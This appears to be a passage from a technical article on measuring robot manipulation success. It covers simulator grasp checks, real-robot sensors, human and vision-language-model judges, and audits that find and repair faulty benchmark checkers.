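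To succeed, the robot must be grasping the object, with its hand within five centimetres of a resting position and its arm close to its resting posture. It must also be almost still and within the collision limit. There is no height condition, but the resting position is 1.25 metres above the robot's base, so an object in the hand will usually have left the surface it stood on.

The 5,000-newton limit applies to a running total of force, so a robot can reach it through one violent crash or many small knocks. An episode lasts 200 steps, so a robot that presses against a cupboard with an average of 25 newtons per step reaches the limit at the end. The total depends on how often the code samples the force, so a tester who samples twice as often would need to double the limit. When Shukla and colleagues lowered the limit to 1,400 newtons, a figure based on industrial safety standards, performance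 fell by 5% to 20% depending on the task.

The code then gives each episode one of nine labels according to its list.

| Label | Event list |
|---|---|
| Straightforward success | Exactly Contact, Grasped, Success |
| Winding success | Starts with Contact, Grasped and ends with Success, with other events in between, such as a drop and a second grasp |
| Success then drop | Contains Success, but the last Dropped comes after the last Grasped |
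| Success then excessive collisions | Contains Success, and the robot passes the collision limit afterwards |
| Excessive collision failure | No Success, and the robot passes the collision limit |
| Mobility failure | Empty, because the robot never touched the object |
| Can't grasp failure | Contact only |
| Dropped failure | No Success, and the last Dropped comes after the last Grasped |
| Too slow failure | No Success, and the last Grasped comes after the last Dropped, but time ran out |

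The last three failure labels apply only if the robot stayed within the collision limit. Shukla and colleagues also use the labels to select recordings for training new policies.

This method has three weaknesses. The first is that "Dropped" means only that the grasp check became false. If the object twists in the fingers and the check fails for a single time step, the list will contain a drop and a second grasp even though the object never left the hand. Requiring the change to last for a few samples, as Li and colleagues do for a grasp, would prevent this.

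Some episodes also fit none of the nine labels as literally defined. If the hand bumps into the object, backs away and then picks it up cleanly, the event list is Contact, Contact, Grasped, Success. The extra contact rules out a straightforward success, and a winding success requires the second event to be a grasp. A tester should add a label for leftover episodes and review them manually.

The contact and grasp events cover only the target object. A robot that picked up the wrong object would produce an empty event list and count as a mobility failure. This is unlikely to matter much in Shukla and colleagues' tests, because the simulator gives the policy the target's exact position. But a VLA has to find the target from the instruction and the camera images, so its tester needs an event list for every object.

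### The cracker box

Shukla and colleagues show how the labels can be used by comparing two kinds of policy for picking up a box of crackers. The Fetch's gripper can hold the box only across its shortest side, so the hand has to approach from a suitable direction. Both kinds of policy learned by trial and error in the simulator, one with all the objects in a task and the other with only the cracker box. In the "tidy house" task, the objects stand in open places such as tables and counters. In the "groceries" task, most of them are in a fridge. The table gives the percentage of pick episodes with each result, in apartments used for training and in new ones.

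| Task and apartments | Policy trained on | Success | Too many collisions | Couldn't grasp | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy house, training | All objects | 29.5 | 34.5 | 28.2 | 7.9 |
| Tidy house, training | Cracker box | 71.6 | 17.3 | 2.5 | 8.6 |
| Tidy house, new | All objects | 33.7 | 33.1 | 24.5 | 8.6 |
| Tidy house, new | Cracker box | 73.4 | 16.7 | 2.0 | 7.9 |
| Groceries, training | All objects | 11.5 | 60.6 | 16.2 | 11.7 |
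| Groceries, training | Cracker box | 52.0 | 25.1 | 8.6 | 14.3 |
| Groceries, new | All objects | 14.2 | 57.2 | 26.9 | 1.7 |
| Groceries, new | Cracker box | 56.2 | 30.5 | 9.7 | 3.7 |

Training on the box alone raises the success rate a lot. According to the labels, failed grasps almost disappear in the tidy house task, while collisions fall only by half. An engineer improving the specialised policy further would therefore gain more from working on how the arm moves around the furniture, since few failed grasps remain.

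The "couldn't grasp" column can be misleading because a robot that exceeds the collision limit fails the episode, often perhaps before it has had a fair chance to grasp the box. In the groceries task in the training apartments, the all-object policy failed to grasp the box in 16.2% of episodes, about twice the specialised policy's 8.6%. But the all-object policy had already lost 60.6% of its episodes to collisions. Among the episodes each policy didn't lose to collisions, the all-object policy failed to grasp the box in 41%, more than three times the specialised policy's 12%.

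### When a check has to be true

The tester still has to decide whether success at any moment is enough or whether it must last until the end of the episode. Li and colleagues record a success as soon as the condition is true. Shukla and colleagues report both measures, and for some objects the choice between them changes which policy looks best. For one object in the tidy house task, a policy trained only on that object succeeded at some point in 81.7% of episodes, compared with 58.3% for a policy trained to imitate recorded examples. At the end of the episode, the figures were 52.8% and 54.2%, so the imitating policy was slightly ahead.

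The specialised policy hardly ever dropped the object after succeeding, but in 28.8% of episodes it picked up the object and then exceeded the collision limit. Whether this should count against the policy depends on the task. In their longer tasks, Shukla and colleagues start the next action as soon as the pick succeeds, so the pick policy stops there. If the robot is supposed to pick up the mug and wait, the state at the end of the episode is the better measure.

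Retries can matter as much. For another object, in the groceries task, the all-object policy had these results on the same set of episodes:

| What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The robot picked up the object without a second try and still had it at the end | 21.6% |
| The robot still had the object at the end, however many tries it needed | 34.0% |
| The robot succeeded at some point | 45.9% |

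The first row, like the second, also required the robot to stay within the collision limit throughout. All three figures are reasonable success rates, and the highest is more than twice the lowest. Someone who wants tins moved between shelves may not mind a second try, but someone who wants wine glasses moved will care mostly about the first row. A report should therefore say how it counts retries, most simply by giving the share of episodes that succeeded on the first grasp next to the share that succeeded eventually.

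Tasks with several steps also need a rule about whether a stage can be undone. A *latched* stage stays passed once it has been true, while a *revocable* stage has to remain true. Li and colleagues use both kinds. In one of their tasks, the robot has to lift a pot and put it on a pad. The lift is latched, because the code stores the greatest height the pot has reached and counts the lift if that was more than six centimetres. At the end, the pot must be on the pad and the grippers open, so a robot that raised the pot, dropped it and then pushed it onto the pad could pass. In another task, the robot has to put a box of tea in a basket and then ring a bell. The placement is revocable, because the box must still be in the basket when the bell rings.

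The tea-box task also has a fixed order, so ringing the bell first doesn't count. A single pick mostly doesn't need an order check, because a robot can't grip a mug before touching it. But order matters if the robot picks up the bowl, puts it down and then picks up the mug. Checks that can be met in any order would count this as a clean pick, while a check that the mug is the first object touched would fail it.

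For "pick up the mug", it makes sense to latch approach, contact and grasp, because each records that the robot did something at least once. The hold should be revocable, so that if the mug falls in the last second of the episode, it counts as dropped.

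## Detecting the same events on a real robot

The formulas over simulator state need the mug's exact position and the force each finger applies to it, and a real robot provides neither. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour, describes true-or-false checks on the final state as confined to simulation, because a physics engine reports an object's position exactly while a camera system only estimates it. On real hardware, testers read other signals that usually accompany a grasp but can also have other causes.

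| Signal | What it detects | Looks like a grasp when | Misses a grasp when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger opening | Something stopped the fingers before they met | A finger jams | The object is thin or soft |
| Motor current | The fingers are pushing against something | The fingers jam or push against each other | The gears hold the grip and the motor rests |
| Wrist force | The hand is carrying extra weight | The hand speeds up, or a cable pulls on it | The object is very light |
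| Touch sensor | Something is pressing on the fingertip | The fingers press on each other | The object touches a part of the finger without a sensor |
| Camera | The object appears to be in the hand | The object is in front of or behind the fingers | The hand hides the object |
| Human rater | Whatever the scoring rules describe | The rater expects this policy to succeed | The rater expects it to fail |

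### Finger opening

Calli, Walsman and colleagues (2015), in *Benchmarking in Manipulation Research*, used the simplest of these signals in the Box and Blocks Test from rehabilitation medicine, which involves moving as many small blocks as possible from one side of a box to the other in a fixed time. Their two-armed PR2 robot chose a random spot among the blocks and closed its gripper there. If the fingers closed fully, the program counted a miss and tried another spot. If they stopped earlier, it treated the block as grasped, moved the hand to the other side and opened it.

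In ten runs of two minutes each, the fingers closed on nothing 65 times. In seven of its 80 drop-offs, the robot had not picked up a block, so about one detected grasp in eleven was wrong. A block may have slipped out after the check, or a finger may have caught on the edge of a block. The rule also doesn't show how many blocks are in the hand. The robot carried two or more in 32 of the 73 successful transfers, and it moved 108 blocks in total.

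The rule suits blocks because they are much wider than any likely error in the measured gripper opening. A credit card, which Calli and colleagues also used as a test object, is less than a millimetre thick. If the measured opening of an empty gripper varies by a millimetre, the tester can't tell whether the gripper is holding the card. A sponge can cause the same problem if the fingers squash it flat. To find the limit for a gripper, the tester can close it empty twenty times and note the largest measured opening.

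A jammed finger causes the opposite error. If grit or a loose cable stops a finger halfway, the gripper stays partly open, as it would if it were holding something. Comparing the opening with the object's known width catches some jams. For example, an opening of five centimetres suggests a jam if the mug is eight centimetres wide and its handle is one centimetre wide. Opening and closing the empty gripper before each episode also helps detect jams.

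### Motor current and wrist force

An electric motor draws more current the harder it pushes, so a rise in current shows that the fingers have met resistance. The fingers of an empty gripper also push against each other once they have closed, so the tester has to read the current together with the opening to detect a grasp. High current at a wide opening means that something is between the fingers or blocking them, while high current at zero opening means that the gripper is empty or holding something very thin.

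Low current can mislead too, because the gears in some grippers lock the fingers in place, so the motor can draw little or no current while the grip stays firm. Friction in the gears can also hide a light touch, which makes current a poor way to detect first contact with an egg.

A force sensor at the wrist, between the arm and the hand, measures the load that the hand carries. The tester notes the reading with an empty hand and subtracts it from later readings. If the robot raises a mug that weighs three newtons, the difference should be three newtons, but it will be smaller if the mug still rests partly on the table. This makes the wrist sensor a good substitute for the simulator's check that only the robot supports the mug. However, it doesn't show how the hand holds the object or what the object is, so a mug hanging from one finger or a bowl of the same weight would also pass.

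The arm should be still during the measurement, because accelerating a one-kilogram hand at one metre per second squared takes one newton, a third of the mug's weight. Even when the arm is still, sensor noise can easily hide a very light object, such as a two-gram potato chip, which adds only 0.02 newtons.

### Touch sensors and cameras

Fingertip touch sensors can detect contacts too light for the motor or wrist sensor to register. In *VeriTouch*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used soft pads that deform under pressure, and worked out when the pads were in contact from how far points on their surface moved. Such pads don't identify what is pressing on them.

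Comparing the touch signal with camera images can reveal false contacts. Wang and colleagues did this to filter artificially generated training recordings. They trained a small AI model on more than 23,000 images from wrist cameras to decide whether at least one fingertip was touching the target, and rejected recordings in which the visible contact and the touch signal didn't line up in time. They also checked whether the touch signals were realistic and whether the force suited the task.

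The researchers tested the three checks together on 460 uncorrupted recordings and 460 corrupted copies, some with invented contacts and some with contacts missing. Their figures imply that the checks accepted about 93% of the uncorrupted recordings and about 35% of the corrupted ones. Agreement between touch and vision is therefore useful evidence that a recording is uncorrupted, but it doesn't prove it.

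A camera has the advantage that it can show which object the robot picked up, but the hand often covers the place where the fingers meet the object, and a single view can be deceptive. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes a robot trying to pick up some grapes. From one camera, the grapes seem to be in the gripper, but two other cameras show them still on the table. The fingers had never closed. An AI model that received all three views answered that the attempt had succeeded.

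Because the signals fail in different ways, a tester can combine them. A reasonable test for whether the robot is holding the mug is to check that the finger opening fits the mug, the wrist load has risen by the mug's weight, and an outside camera shows the mug in the hand. If the signals disagree, a person should look at the recording.

### Stage scores in VeriTouch

Wang and colleagues also scored separate stages on a real robot, to find out where extra training data helped. They used five tasks: picking up a potato chip, picking up an egg, pressing a charger into a power strip, pulling back a toy car so that it drives off, and wiping a whiteboard. Each trial received three scores:

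- *Approach* is 1 if the hand reaches the vicinity of the target and 0 otherwise. This is a judgement by eye, without a calibrated distance. A hand near the egg counts even if it is badly aligned for a grasp.
- *Contact* is 1 if the robot achieves the interaction that the task needs. It must get hold of the chip, egg or eraser, secure the car in a controlled grasp, or press effectively on the charger. Accidental brushes and closing the gripper on nothing earn no credit. A robot that makes contact and then fails the task keeps its credit.
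- *Success* is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 if it fails, with half a point for wiping off only some of the marks on the whiteboard.

The researchers tested each version of the policy on ten unfamiliar layouts per task, with three trials per layout, for a total of 150 trials. The denominator for every stage includes all trials, even those that never reached the previous stage.

| Training data | Approach | Contact | Success |
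|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings only | 94.0% | 54.7% | 33.0% |
| Four generated recordings for every real one | 100.0% | 80.0% | 67.0% |

Because the counts share a denominator, the drops between stages show where trials were lost. The first version approached the target in 141 trials and made contact in 82, a drop of 59. The second approached in 150 and made contact in 120, a drop of 30. Between contact and success, the first lost 32.5 points and the second 19.5. The extra data therefore seems to have helped both with getting hold of the object and with what came afterwards.

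The size of the first drop depends partly on where the rater draws the line for "vicinity". In one example, the first version got close to the egg but didn't line up with it. This counts as a good approach and a missing contact, although many engineers would blame the approach. If the rule required the egg to be between the fingertips, some contact failures would become approach failures, even though the robot behaved the same way. "Contact" is also much stricter here than in the simulator formulas, because in four of the five tasks it means a grasp.

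### Making human scores trustworthy

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that researchers report their success criteria, starting conditions and number of runs, and describe failures in words. For stage scores, the criteria should be specific enough that two strangers would score a trial the same way. "The hand gets near the egg" is too vague, but the tester could put a ring of tape around the egg and check whether the fingertips crossed it. Setting the criteria before the first trial also keeps them fair, because nobody knows yet which version would favour which policy.

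Raters also need an "unclear" option. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), one person labeled 200 videos from public robot datasets, and the outcome was unclear in 65 of them. Without that option, a rater would have to guess on such videos. It is better to have someone score the trial at the robot, or to record it from more angles.

Every policy should start from the same scenes, because otherwise one of them may get easier scenes. Wang and colleagues set up their layouts from ten reference photographs per task. In another experiment, they laid the live camera image over a reference image and adjusted the objects until the two matched.

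Finally, raters should not know which policy is running. A researcher who has spent months on one policy may count a near miss as an approach for that policy and as a failure for the other. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM team, 2025) compared policies through blind, randomised trials. In such a trial, a computer picks the next policy at random and hides its name until the rater has entered the score. The random order also prevents gradual changes, such as fingertip wear or fading daylight, from always affecting the same policy.

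Blinding works less well if one policy has a recognisable habit, such as a slight tremble before it grasps. A second person who scores the recordings independently can then show how far the results depend on the rater. The published stage rules for VeriTouch don't mention blinding. It matters most for the approach score because that score isn't based on a measured distance.

### Vision-language models as judges

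One experiment can produce thousands of episodes, too many for people to watch. Wan and colleagues compare methods of judging episodes by how easy to obtain, early and frequent their verdicts are, and by how informative a high score is about the task. They find that methods with easier, earlier and more frequent verdicts tend to have less informative scores. Human verdicts are close to the intended goal of the task but take a lot of work. Signals from inside the policy, such as its own uncertainty, take almost no work to collect but reflect the policy more than the outcome.

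Many researchers now judge success more cheaply with a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and produces an answer. They give the model the instruction and a recording, and it outputs whether the robot succeeded. To measure how reliable these answers are, Navasardyan and colleagues collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. They ran 13 models on these attempts and compared the answers with the sources' own labels.

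They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, however many of the attempts are failures. Plain accuracy can be misleading when most attempts are failures. One judge had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. On a set of 30 failures and 30 successes, it labelled all the failures and 28 of the successes as failures.

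The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77 across the sources. No judge exceeded 0.60 on the hardest source, which consists of short clips from assembly tasks. These clips include failed approaches, grasps and lifts, so this source comes closest to testing whether a model can judge separate stages. The parts are small and the tasks need precision, so judges may do better with a mug. But the result gives little reason to trust such a judge with an untested grasp check.

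Navasardyan and colleagues also inspected some of the errors by hand, mostly those of one model. The models usually detected when a robot handled the wrong object, but often missed fingers closing on nothing or an object slipping out. When the evidence was unclear, the model they inspected most tended to answer "success". In one case, it reported an apple in a bowl, although the robot had dropped the apple on the way and the bowl was empty. The researchers stress that this inspection followed no fixed protocol and covered only a small share of the errors.

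Some of the difficulty comes from the images, in which the fingers may take up only a few dozen pixels. When Gemini 3 Flash picked out the important region and judged a recording cropped to it, its average rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong answers but turned 160 right ones wrong. None of the judges used force readings, although some of the sources had recorded them.

Newer judges do much better on familiar robots. Chen trained the model RoboJev-27B on about 52,600 episodes, including some from the same robot and setting as one of the tests. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on that test but only 78.2% on robots and laboratories that were new to it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% and 77.8%, although it received only four images per episode, while RoboJev received ten, plus the last image from any other cameras. A judge's good result on one robot is therefore weak evidence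 that it will do well on another. With so few images, a judge can also miss a brief touch or slip.

### Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge correctly labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures. If a policy truly succeeds in 20 of 100 episodes, the judge recognises about 15 of the successes and wrongly passes about 18 of the 80 failures, so it reports a success rate of about 34%. If the policy succeeds in 90 episodes, the same judge reports about 72%. The judge therefore overstates a weak policy's success rate and understates a strong one's, which shrinks the gap between these two from 70 percentage points to 38.

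If the tester knows how often the judge is right, this effect can be reversed. Let *p* be the true success rate, *q* the rate that the judge reports, *a* the share of successes it recognises and *b* the share of failures it recognises. Then:

- q = a × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p)
- p = (q + b − 1) ÷ (a + b − 1)

With *a* and *b* both at 0.77, a reported 34% gives (0.34 − 0.23) ÷ 0.54, which is about 20%.

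The tester needs *a* and *b* separately, and balanced accuracy gives only their average. A judge that recognises 90% of successes and 64% of failures also has a balanced accuracy of 0.77. It would report a success rate of about 47% for the policy that truly succeeds 20% of the time. If the tester assumed equal errors and used 0.77 for both *a* and *b*, the formula would return 44%.

The correction also magnifies random error. Dividing by 0.54 turns an error of one percentage point in the reported rate into an error of nearly two. For a judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.60, the divisor is only 0.2, so one point becomes five. At 0.50 the divisor is zero, and the success rate can't be estimated from the judge's answers. The formula can also return impossible values. With the 77% judge, a reported rate of 20% gives an estimated true rate of about −6%, which means that chance has affected the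 count or that the assumed values of *a* and *b* are wrong.

The tester estimates the two values by having people score a random sample of episodes from the same robot, cameras and task, then comparing their scores with the judge's. Published values from another laboratory are a poor substitute, as the drop in RoboJev's results shows. Even with good estimates, the formula corrects only the overall rate and doesn't identify which episodes the judge got wrong.

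The values of *a* and *b* can also differ between policies on the same robot. Slip, the invented policy that loses its grip on the mug, and Stray, which picks up the bowl instead, both succeed half the time. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successes, 90% of wrong-object failures and only 50% of slips. It would report success rates of 70% for Slip and 50% for Stray. If the tester pooled the failures of both policies, *b* would be 0.7, and the formula would turn these rates into 67% and 33%. The correction would widen the reported gap even though the policies succeed equally often, so the tester should estimate *a* and *b* for each policy separately.

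## Checking that the checks are right

A simulator supplies exact positions and forces, but a check that reads them can still test the wrong thing. A *false pass* is a report of success when the robot did not do what the instruction asked, and a *false failure* is a report of failure when it did. Song and colleagues call these errors phantom success and silent failure, respectively, but "silent" has no fixed meaning in the field. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026), the silent cases are false passes, in which readings from the robot's joints suggest success but the simulator shows that the object is in the wrong place.

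Developers often test a checker by running a demonstration through it. RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, comes with a scripted expert, a program that is given the objects' locations and solves each task in the intended way. The benchmark uses a starting scene only if the expert passes the checker in that scene.

A successful run by an expert shows that the checker accepts one way of doing the task. A learned policy may stop halfway or find another way. In one RoboTwin task, the robot should shake a bottle, but the checker passes a robot that lifts the bottle three centimetres and never shakes it. In another, the robot should pick up two bottles, one with each arm. The checker fails a robot that does this away from the centre of the table, though working at the centre isn't part of the instruction. Testing the checker with an expert that always shakes the bottle and works at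 the centre reveals neither error.

### How SimAudit finds a faulty check

Song and colleagues built SimAudit, a program that uses AI models to search for such errors. Its four steps are read, guess, stage and review. The researchers illustrate them with a RoboTwin task in which the robot must place a computer mouse on a stand.

In the *read* step, a language model receives the instruction and the checker's code. It writes down what the instruction requires and then, separately, what the code accepts, so that the code doesn't influence its reading of the task. In the mouse task, the instruction requires the mouse to be on the stand. The code requires the mouse to be within three centimetres of the stand horizontally and the commands to both grippers to be "open". It doesn't check the mouse's height or whether the mouse touches the stand.

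In the *guess* step, the model proposes up to four states in which the checker and a person would disagree, and predicts the checker's verdict for each. Its proposals for the mouse included the robot holding the mouse above the stand and never setting it down, and the robot pushing the stand along with the mouse.

In the *stage* step, the model writes a short program that creates the state in the unmodified simulator, using the robot's own motions wherever possible. The robot grasps the mouse, carries it over the stand, raises it and receives the command to open its gripper. The checker returns "false" before the command and "true" one physics step later. The episode then ends with the mouse still in the gripper, 21 centimetres above the stand.

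In the *review* step, a vision-language model without access to the code judges from several camera images whether the robot has done the task. For the mouse, it judged that the robot had not, so the case counted as a defect. The reviewer rejects a case if the pictures contradict the claim or if the checker's verdict was reasonable. It also rejects states that the program created by moving an object directly and that no robot could produce, such as a mug floating in the air.

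### From 568 guesses to 61 defects

| Result of the audit | Number |
|---|---|
| Tasks audited | 142 |
| States proposed | 568 |
| States in which the checker gave the predicted verdict | 183 |
| Distinct defects after review | 61 |
| False passes among the defects | 40 |
| False failures among the defects | 21 |

The 61 defects affect 49 tasks in three benchmarks. RoboTwin had 20 false passes and 11 false failures. RoboCasa365, a set of kitchen tasks, had 17 false passes and one false failure. RoboDojo, which has both simulated and real tasks, had three false passes and nine false failures, so a general claim that simulated success rates are too high would be wrong for RoboDojo.

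The review step removed many false alarms. On RoboTwin, the checker gave the predicted verdict in 91 states. The reviewer rejected 59 of these, mostly because no robot could have reached them. Another state repeated a known defect, which left 31.

The remaining defects are probably real. Two people independently confirmed all 61 and found no real defect in a random sample of 50 rejected cases. Human confirmation matters because vision-language models are poor at judging contact, as Navasardyan and colleagues found.

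The study doesn't show how many defects the search missed. In 385 of the proposed states, the checker did not give the predicted verdict, and the search can't find errors that the model doesn't propose. The 93 tasks without a reported defect may still have faulty checkers. But the audit cost only $0.78 and took 18 minutes per task on average, so other benchmark developers could easily run one.

### Five causes of wrong verdicts

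Song and colleagues assign each defect one main cause.

| Cause | Example | False passes | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missing condition:** the checker leaves out something the instruction requires | It passes a bottle that the robot lifted but did not shake | 17 | 0 |
| **Unstated requirement:** the checker demands something the instruction doesn't mention | It rejects a figure 8 that is upside down, although it looks the same | 0 | 15 |
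| **Proxy signal:** the checker reads an indirect signal instead of the physical fact | It treats an "open" command as a release | 10 | 6 |
| **Loose geometry:** the checker accepts too large a region | It counts a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside the cup | 10 | 0 |
| **Transient success:** the checker accepts a condition that holds only briefly | It passes a stack of blocks that is already toppling | 3 | 0 |

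A checker accepts invalid work when it has too few conditions and rejects valid work when it has too many. Only proxy signals caused both kinds of error.

Many of the RoboCasa365 defects come from shared code that tests only contact and horizontal distance, so every task that uses this code has the same weakness. One checker counts fruit lying beside an overturned colander as being in it, and another accepts an upside-down mug under a coffee machine.

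### Why the gripper command misleads

RoboTwin's checkers determine whether a gripper is open from the last command sent to it. A value above 0.8 counts as a release, and a value below 0.2 counts as a grasp.

False passes arise because the command changes before the fingers move. In the first physics step after an "open" command, the fingers still press on the object, but the checker reads the gripper as open. If the object is in the accepted region, the episode ends at that step as a success. In a task to stamp a mat with a seal, the checker reports success before the seal has touched the mat.

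The checker reports false failures when a policy opens the gripper far enough without sending an extreme value. For example, if the robot puts a cup on its coaster, lets go and moves its arm away, the checker still reports failure if the last gripper command was 0.7. A completed grasp can also be marked as a failure if the closing command stays above 0.2.

Some of these false passes are only slightly early. Song and colleagues took ten RoboTwin cases in which the checker passed an object that was still in the gripper, eight of them because of the command, and let the simulation continue. In all ten, the object ended up in the right place. However, the checker would also pass a policy that stopped there and never finished the task. The recorded episode ends too early to distinguish that policy from one that is about to let go, so the tester has to let the simulation continue.

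### Repairing a checker

Song and colleagues corrected each checker's measurements before its conditions, because a condition is unreliable if the measurement behind it is wrong. They first replaced commands with physical measurements, so a gripper now counts as holding an object if its parts exert force on it, and as having released the object if they don't. They then added any missing conditions that the instruction required and removed those it didn't ask for.

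Finally, they required the repaired conditions to hold for one second. This rule rejects a stack of three blocks with an overhang that satisfied the original checker in one test but was falling within 60 milliseconds.

Requiring a condition to hold for one second makes sense for a lasting result, such as a cup on a coaster. The same rule shouldn't apply to the contact when a robot presses a bell, because a proper press may be shorter than that. A latched check, which stays passed once contact occurs, would work better there.

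To test the repairs, the researchers reran the scripted experts, and the new checkers accepted 1,233 expert episodes. They also kept the states that had revealed the 61 defects as *regression tests*, which developers rerun after every change to check that old errors haven't returned. The expert episodes show that the repaired checkers still accept the intended way of doing each task, but not whether they reject other valid ways, so the 21 corrected false failures are particularly useful to keep.

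### Scoring released policies again

The staged states show that an error is possible, but not that policies often run into it. Song and colleagues therefore ran released policies and scored the same episodes with both the original and the repaired checkers. They kept each policy running after the original checker reported success, so a policy that let go of the object a moment later could still be counted as successful.

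The effect was largest in "click bell", where the robot has to press a bell. The original checker accepts any contact point the simulator reports, even across an air gap of up to two centimetres. π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, lost every success the original checker had given it, because its gripper stopped above the bell. X-VLA fell from 95% to 20%, and LingBot-VA kept all its successes. LingBot-VA's result probably rests on few episodes, since the published counts imply that it ran about five per task, while the other policies ran about twenty.

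RoboTwin's simulator can list a contact between two objects separated by an air gap. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* that each object has a ten-millimetre margin, and that the simulator can list a contact once two margins overlap. Two margins add up to the two-centimetre gap. A check that requires a measurable force would avoid the error, because objects that don't touch don't press on each other.

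Across whole sets of tasks, the changes were smaller. The table shows five of the policies.

| Benchmark | Policy | Original success rate | Repaired success rate | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 93.9% | 90.8% | 3.3% |
| RoboTwin | π0.5 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 5.6% |
| RoboCasa365 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 38.2% | 34.8% | 6.1% |
| RoboDojo | Rex-M1 | 35.5% | 40.0% | 4.5% |
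| RoboDojo | VPP | 30.0% | 39.1% | 9.1% |

VPP had the largest share of changed verdicts, at 9.1%. The RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo rows cover only tasks in which the audit found a defect, so the share over the full benchmarks would probably be lower. The RoboTwin rows cover all 50 tasks. π0.5's success rate on RoboTwin fell by less than its share of changed verdicts because some episodes lost credit and others gained it. Evo-1, for example, gained credit in "move stapler pad", where it had no successes under the original checker and succeeded in most episodes under the repaired one. It had put the stapler on the pad, but a few degrees off the angle the original checker required, which the instruction doesn't mention.

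The number of defects is a poor guide to their effect. Almost half of RoboTwin's defects involved the gripper command, but correcting them accounted for only 15 of the 175 passes that the five policies lost, probably because most policies did open their fingers after sending the command. Pressing without touching accounted for 92 of the lost passes, in just three tasks.

### If only the ranking matters

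The order of the policies stayed the same on all three benchmarks, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who only wants to know which of several clearly different policies does best overall. But on RoboDojo, Rex-M1's lead over VPP shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 0.9, or one episode out of the 110 run for each policy. A stable overall order also doesn't mean the scores on individual tasks were right. The original "click bell" scores would have badly misled anyone choosing a robot to press buttons.

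Rankings are less reliable when the policies are close variants. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared π0.5 with three versions that run faster by skipping or reusing some of its calculations. These shortcuts add no ability, but the faster versions scored higher than the full policy on some tasks. The researchers suspected the benchmarks, so they audited seven by hand.

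Recording a video of every episode would have made the evaluation take 85% longer, so the researchers plotted the paths of the objects and hands against the region the checker accepts, and watched videos only where a plot looked suspicious. They found 22 bugs, where the code departs from the intended task, and four design limitations, where the code works as written but doesn't capture enough of what happens. The table compares the full policy with one faster version per task.

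| Task | Problem | Full policy, before and after the fix | Faster version, before and after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put bottles in a bin | A bottle could roll into the bin without a grasp | 24%, 24% | 28%, 22% |
| Place a shoe on a mat | The checker required the toe to point one way, but the instruction didn't | 65%, 74% | 68%, 69% |
| Place a fan on a pad | The fan weighed 10 grams instead of 600 | 40%, 38% | 61%, 33% |

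In all three tasks, the faster version led before the fix and the full policy led afterwards. Some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but papers report gaps like these as improvements.

The bottle task can be passed without a grasp, which is a design limitation. A faster version knocked a bottle off the table, and the bottle rolled into the accepted region. The fix requires the gripper to be above the bin at some point during the 250 milliseconds before the bottle enters. This is easy to program, but it is still a proxy, because the gripper can be above the bin without holding the bottle.

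Even a correct grasp check can be misleading, as it was with the fan. A grip near the fan's edge holds it at 10 grams but lets it slip at 600 grams. The scores were lower after the fix partly because the policies had trained on the light fan. After further training with the heavier fan, the full policy reached 53% and the faster version 45%.

Several bugs affected the task before the robot moved:

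- A RoboCasa task could choose the same counter as the starting place and the destination, so the robot had succeeded before it did anything. After the repair, π0.5's success rate fell from 20% to zero.
- In VLABench, an instruction asked the robot to pick up a mahjong tile, but the checker also required it to put the tile on a mat. Removing this requirement raised the full policy's success rate from 18% to 35%.
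- LIBERO-PRO took some instructions from outdated file names, so a policy could receive "turn on the stove" when the checker required the stove to be off. On one group of tasks, correcting the instructions raised the full policy from 0.4% to 53.2%.

A tester who saw only the original 0.4% might have concluded that the policy couldn't control its arm.

### When the simulator gets contact wrong

A check can also read the simulator's state correctly when that state is physically wrong. Zhou and colleagues looked for such faults in five benchmarks, using a tool that records every physics step and can replay an episode exactly.

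The most important fault for grasp tests is an object sticking to an open gripper or passing through it. In one RoboLab benchmark episode, a plate rose ten centimetres with a single finger while the gripper was fully open. A grasp check that requires force from two opposing fingers would reject this episode, but a lift check based on height and contact would pass it.

To find such cases, the researchers flagged an episode if, half a second after the gripper opened, the object touched only the fingers and then moved at least ten centimetres with them. The rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes. The researchers checked 20 and found a real fault in ten. Leaving out all 179 raised π0.5's success rate from 28.1% to 29.2% and that of another policy, GR00T N1.7, from 8.8% to 9.1%. The real effect is probably smaller. About half of the flags seem to be false alarms, and removing the flagged episodes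 was bound to raise the rates because all but five were failures. The researchers have not repaired this fault.

They did repair another one, in which the simulator throws an object out of its container. In a RoboTwin episode, LingBot-VA put a can in a basket and let go. The physics engine, the part of the simulator that calculates motion and contact, wrongly found that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall by more than two centimetres, and pushed them apart in a single four-millisecond step. The can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, and it flew out of the basket. The checker correctly reported that the basket was empty, so changing the checker would not have helped.

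On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures included such an ejection. The researchers traced the fault to one fixed number in the engine's collision code and changed it. In new runs, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, compared with 89 before, and no object flew out. On 39 other tasks, its results barely changed, from 721 to 719 successes in 780 episodes.

The same fault affected RoboTwin's scripted expert. In the can task, the benchmark had discarded 22 starting scenes because the expert failed, and 16 of those failures included an ejection. The fault therefore also influenced which scenes were used to test the policies.

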